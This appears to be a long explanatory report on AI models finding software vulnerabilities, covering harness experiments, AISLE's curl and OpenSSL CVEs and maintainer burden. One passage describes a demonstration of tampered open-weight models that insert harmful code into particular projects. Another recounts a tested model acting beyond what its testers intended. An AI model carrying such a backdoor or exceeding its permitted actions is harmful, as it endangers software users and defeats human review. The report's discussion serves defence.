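A 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD was much harder, because a model had to work out what happens when very large numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b reproduced the whole chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classed the OpenBSD code as robust.

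Two days after Fort published the results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then gave several of the models both versions, three times each in most cases. They found the flaw every time in the faulty code, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also reported it every time in the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six runs.

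This badly weakens the original result, since a model that answers "vulnerable" whatever it sees would also have passed the first test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Fort took the false positives as support for his view, because they show why a model needs a system around it to check its answers. He has a point, but the small models' perfect score is then little evidence of how useful they are on their own.

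### From one function to a whole kernel

A more basic objection to the test is that most of the search is over once somebody has picked out the faulty function and mentioned that an attacker controls the length. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. If a model wrongly flagged one file in a hundred, the real flaw would be hard to find among about 350 false reports. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a good harness produces such excerpts by itself.

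A week later Fort released a free program, nano-analyzer, to show this. *System Over Model* describes it as a deliberately simple scanner that handles each file separately. A cheap model first writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. A second request uses the briefing to look for flaws. The model then reviews each finding over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code for evidence, and another call to a model makes the final decision. The program never runs the code it examines.

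Fort first tried it on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, 1,653 lines long, with six models. Three of them had also taken the earlier test, so their results can be compared:

| Model | Single function: flaw found | Single function: repair recognised | Whole file with nano-analyzer: flaw found | Whole file with nano-analyzer: repair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
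| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Together, the three models gave eight correct verdicts out of nine on the repaired code, up from five, but found the real flaw six times, down from nine. That is roughly what one would expect from adding sceptical reviewers. The sample is tiny, however, and the models also had more code to read and no hint from Fort. For the repaired file, he counted only false reports of this flaw, so his count excludes any other false alarms.

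He then ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel for ten hours, using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones more closely, with the help of coding assistants, and found several real, previously unfixed bugs. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100 in model fees.

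That answers much of the objection, because nobody told the model where to look. People or stronger tools still had to sort the results, and Fort wrote that nano-analyzer would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found. AISLE later wrote that nano-analyzer had reproduced the Mythos finding when run on the full kernel, but Fort's post reports that test only for the single file. He argued that a larger scan would give the same result because the program treats each file separately, but a reviewer would also have to pick the flaw out of hundreds of findings.

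The security researcher clearbluejar tried something in between in *System Over Model, Tested*, running two open-weight models that fit on a home computer's graphics card on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. At first both seemed to fail. Gemma 4 31B cited a safety check that the code did not contain, and GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw but reached no conclusion about whether it was real. On repeated runs of the relevant steps, Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it as a finding in 11 of 14.

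The false positives were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings, and clearbluejar read them all and found one real defect, which was not the Mythos flaw. So clearbluejar added a step in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code. That cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar gave the new filter the Mythos flaw separately, it kept it five times out of five. This is better evidence for Fort's thesis than his own first test, because the model stayed the same and only the harness changed. (clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, and so has some interest in the result.)

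Two other tests support this. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of a harness called IronCurtain reports that it reproduced findings like those of Mythos, and found new zero-days, with commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. For *Beyond Fable*, the German security firm SRLabs ran a small Qwen model on a laptop and got about as many findings as from much larger cloud models, "but only with the right scaffolding". A similar number of findings does not mean that they were equally good.

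The model matters much more when the task is to write an exploit. Anthropic had its earlier model Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Fort accepts that Mythos is ahead here but says defenders need exploits less often than they need reliable discovery and patching. Baloo's argument against gating suggests that defenders need exploits fairly often, to check whether a flaw is real. AISLE added "proof of exploitability" to its product in October 2026.

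### Trusting the model

Running a model on one's own machines keeps the code private and removes the risk that a provider cuts off access, but it does not show that the model is safe. Baloo told Open Source Security that whether a model is safe was her bigger concern. She said that even a company that has settled the cost and chosen a supplier still has to ask, "How do you know you can trust any model?"

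Her colleagues at AISLE had given her a reason to worry in July 2026, when they showed that somebody can tamper with a model so that it appears to do its job but inserts harmful code into particular projects. They did this with models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, chosen from different parts of the world to show that the problem was not confined to one country's developers. A company that downloads an open-weight model to avoid depending on an American provider could therefore get one that has been tampered with. Disconnecting the model from the network would not help much if the harmful code went out in an approved patch.

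Baloo also worries about models that nobody has tampered with. She cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. As she described it, a model was tested in an environment that was too permissive, possibly with its safeguards lowered. Tighter isolation would have limited what it could do. But she saw a deeper problem in the gap between what the testers intended and what the model did, and said our understanding of how to control this was "absolutely" insufficient.

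Her answer is to use several layers of protection, as is usual in security, so that no single failure is fatal. AISLE's separate checking agents, tests and human approval fit that principle, though agents that share a tampered model may share its blind spots. Human approval depends least on the model, but Baloo also said that people struggle to follow how models reason and how much they do. A developer who can carefully read six patches a day will probably start approving them unread if the system works as fast as AISLE hopes and sends six hundred.

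## What AISLE has found, and what it costs to fix

Most of the public evidence about AISLE's findings comes from open-source maintainers, who can reject whatever the company sends them. Baloo told Open Source Security that AISLE had staked its reputation on two projects, first OpenSSL and then curl. People had already searched both so thoroughly that few easy flaws were left.

A maintainer's verdict is better evidence than a benchmark score. Fort (2026) points out in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the answers to a benchmark may be in a model's training data, whereas maintainers judge new findings in code that people are using. The curl project assigns its own CVEs. Its security team decides whether a report describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and rates each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical. The team can't tell from AISLE's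 reports how many vulnerabilities AISLE missed.

### OpenSSL, OpenEMR and the running total

On 27 January 2026, AISLE announced that it had found 12 new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. In its advisory, OpenSSL rated one as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. The high-severity one was an unchecked copy into memory, like the FreeBSD flaw that Fort later used in his small-model test. An attacker could use it to crash the program, or possibly to run code on the machine.

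In April, AISLE announced 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free medical records system. By AISLE's count, 100,000 healthcare providers use it to treat 200 million patients. AISLE called all 38 critical in the headline of its press release, which should carry less weight than the severity ratings OpenSSL and curl give to their own flaws.

The OpenEMR flaws matter a great deal to patients, but they are weaker evidence that AISLE is unusually skilled. OpenEMR is written in the PHP language, and the host of Open Source Security recalled an old joke about "PHP golf", in which people who wanted credit for a CVE picked a random PHP project and looked for flaws. He said an AI model would now find plenty of flaws in almost any PHP project, while curl and OpenSSL were "different beasts".

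In July 2026, AISLE listed 261 CVEs, 115 of which it classed as high or critical, in 67 projects. By mid-October it claimed more than 500 in over 100 codebases. Searching more projects raises the total whether or not the scanner has improved, and the total counts trivial and dangerous flaws equally.

Since late August, AISLE has also had authority to assign CVEs to flaws it finds in other people's software. Baloo reasonably presented this as help for small projects that cannot assign their own. But a CVE assigned by AISLE is not an independent assessment of its work, so the results from curl are more informative than the total number of CVEs.

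### curl up to June 2026

AISLE began reporting flaws to curl in autumn 2025, when bad AI-written reports were overwhelming the project. According to Stenberg's *curl security moves again*, curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, ended in late January 2026. It had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities over seven years. AISLE says its findings led to five CVEs and 24 pull requests in the months before the bounty closed. The maintainers began using AISLE's system themselves in February.

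In May, Stenberg reviewed a Mythos scan of curl's 176,000 lines of C code and concluded that one finding deserved a CVE, with a low rating. AISLE believes that his post about it set off a wave of research on curl. However, the number of reports was already rising, and in April Stenberg described the volume as "intense" on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). The blog's release notes list four vulnerabilities for March, eight for April and 18 for June, a record for one release.

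AISLE found six of those 18. By AISLE's count, the next most successful AI security company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. In his notes for the June release on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg rates one of AISLE's six as medium severity and the other five as low.

One of the low-severity flaws had been in curl since March 2001, which AISLE says makes it the oldest vulnerability reported in the project. Some programs identify themselves to a server with a certificate. If a program switched to a different certificate, curl could still send the next request over the connection opened with the old one, so the server would treat the request as coming from the wrong client. SecurityWeek noted that the flaw affected applications built on curl's library, not the command-line tool.

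### The August test

On 24 August, nine days before the next release, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that only three CVEs were pending. He reported that Mythos could find no more and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. AISLE scanned the code, and the next day he posted the score as "Mythos 0, AISLE 29".

Within days, curl's security team had assigned CVEs to six of AISLE's findings. Stenberg's notice listing all six is in the archive of security mailing lists hosted by Openwall (2026). The team rated them all low severity. One concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store on a visitor's machine. A server at the bare address co.uk could set a cookie that curl would then send to any site ending in .co.uk. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to control co.uk.

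Stenberg had published the other tools' results before AISLE started, so AISLE could not have picked a flattering comparison afterwards. Fort called the comparison unusually clean for this reason. But Baloo said her colleagues reworked the scanner for the occasion and pushed it to find more than usual, so the score compares two existing tools with one that its makers had just tuned for the contest. Mythos's zero means only that it had nothing new to report, since curl had already dealt with its earlier findings.

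AISLE still found real flaws that two leading AI companies' tools had missed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux releases, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing in Linux: "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow..."

Baloo remembered eight CVEs when she told the story in September. The right number for that release is six, but the August search probably led to ten in total. Four other AISLE flaws, which curl published in October, have report numbers very close to that of one AISLE submitted in late August, which suggests that they came from the same search. The developers had fixed two of those four in the September release, before the project published CVEs for them.

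### Checking the 75% claim

On 14 October, the day curl 8.23.0 came out, AISLE announced that it accounted for 75% of the release's CVEs. Stenberg had asked the company for a comprehensive security review. A week before the release, he wrote that it would fix 22 vulnerabilities, but other reports give 24. AISLE's percentage fits the higher figure, because 75% of 24 is 18, while 75% of 22 is not a whole number. The project may have added two vulnerabilities to the list in the final week.

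The credits that curl publishes allow a partial check of the claim. For each old version, the project lists the flaws that affect it and the people who found and fixed them. The list for version 8.8.0, from 2024, includes 14 flaws published on 14 October. It credits AISLE's researchers with 11 of these (79%), Anthropic with one and two other people with one each. The list leaves out flaws that developers introduced after 8.8.0, so AISLE would need seven of the remaining ten to reach 18 out of 24. The claim is plausible, and AISLE's share was at least 11 in 24, or 46%.

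All 11 were rated low severity, however. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the most serious flaw in the release with OSS Scanner, a new service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and reported it on 15 September. Stenberg called it one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time and rated it high severity. The project had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

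The attack begins when somebody uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. curl frees the memory it used for the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. Later, curl can write data from the server into the same memory and then follow the pointer, which may lead it to run the attacker's code. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes and the memory has to be laid out in the right way, so Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash. He still brought the release forward by two weeks.

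AISLE searched curl three weeks before Tong's report. Version 8.22.0, released in between on 2 September, very probably already contained the flaw, in which case AISLE's scanner missed it. AISLE has found far more vulnerabilities in curl than Anthropic has, but Anthropic found the most important one. A project that can get both searches should do so if it has enough people to review the results.

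### Forty-five reports in one email

In late October, curl enrolled in OSS Scanner. Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg went through the results in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers' verdicts can be put beside those on AISLE's August reports, as AISLE gives them:

| Maintainers' verdict | AISLE, August 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
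|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 6 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 22 | 36 |
| Not a flaw | 1 | 4 |
| Total reports | 29 | 45 |

On these figures, about 21% of AISLE's reports were vulnerabilities, against 11% of OSS Scanner's. That does not show that AISLE's system is twice as good. OSS Scanner searched the code more than two months later, after curl's developers had fixed dozens of flaws that AISLE and others had found, so fewer were left. By then the maintainers had also begun to treat far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs more often, and they might have rejected some of AISLE's August findings under this stricter standard.

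The two tools look more alike in the share of their reports that described a real problem, which was 28 of 29 for AISLE and 41 of 45 for OSS Scanner. Stenberg complained that OSS Scanner labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. One report was worse because it had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

### A month without reports

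By the summer of 2026, curl's maintainers were exhausted. The project has one full-time developer, Stenberg, and otherwise relies largely on volunteers. He wrote that the team had time for fewer new features than it wanted before the June release because of the work on vulnerability reports.

So the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. They caught up on neglected code and documentation, and some of them travelled. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have persuaded worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though some may not have known that they depended on curl.

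Stenberg says reports of invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The project has received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and they are typically accurate. But they are also repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and many describe a combination of settings that nobody is likely to use. The maintainers still have to read them because one of them may be like Tong's.

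They can't just refuse to give CVEs to minor vulnerabilities, either, because the CVE programme has an appeals process through which somebody else could assign one.

On 26 October, the project began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Anyone can now read these reports on GitHub, comment on them and propose fixes, while high and critical ones stay private until a release fixes them. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the public flaws and that each report would take as much work as before, but he hoped more people would share that work.

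An attacker who reads about a medium-severity flaw on GitHub may have several weeks to exploit it before the release that fixes it. The maintainers accepted that risk because flaws were being found faster than they could fix them in private.

### Who writes the patch

If speed of repair decides the contest, as Baloo argues, a report with a good patch helps much more than one without. Baloo said AISLE tells maintainers where the flaw is, suggests a fix and, when possible, includes code that demonstrates the problem. Stenberg asks for all of this in his advice to people who report flaws. He wrote that even a patch that gets 80% of the way there is useful.

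AISLE's patches have saved curl's developers less work than one might hope. In June, AISLE said its platform had generated the fixes for three of its six CVEs. The curl credits support this, naming AISLE's researcher Joshua Rogers as an author of three fixes, one of them with Stenberg. Of the 11 AISLE flaws on the October list, Rogers fixed one and curl's developers fixed ten. AISLE may have sent patches for those too, since the credits name only who wrote the final fix. Even so, the company made a much smaller share of the repairs than of the discoveries.

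OSS Scanner also sent many patches. Stenberg wrote that some were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. When he published his account, 11 of the bugs still hadn't been fixed.

AISLE has chosen to report minor bugs as well as vulnerabilities, which adds to the load. Baloo said her colleagues had debated whether to filter them out and decided to send more of them. Small bugs can accumulate, she argued, and cause trouble in later versions of the code. She also said that AISLE was not collecting CVEs, which have no merit in themselves and exist to tell people about a problem. (AISLE's marketing takes a different view. Fort's post ends its account of the August test with "six to zero".)

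Her first argument is sound, and the two August findings that curl fixed before publishing CVEs for them are good examples. But a bug that no user has encountered may not be worth a volunteer's time. Stenberg wrote that if OSS Scanner's findings stayed so trivial, it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part. He has been much warmer about AISLE, praising its engineers for listening to the project's maintainers and adjusting to what they wanted. That responsiveness probably matters as much as the patches, because a maintainer can ask a person to send fewer reports this week but can't do that when 45 arrive in one automated email.

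A finished fix for curl can also take a long time to reach users. Apple has included curl in every version of macOS since September 2001. Stenberg writes in *25 years on Apple computers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that Apple has updated curl reasonably well but has never used a very recent version. Other manufacturers build curl into cars and household appliances, where an update may take years or never come.
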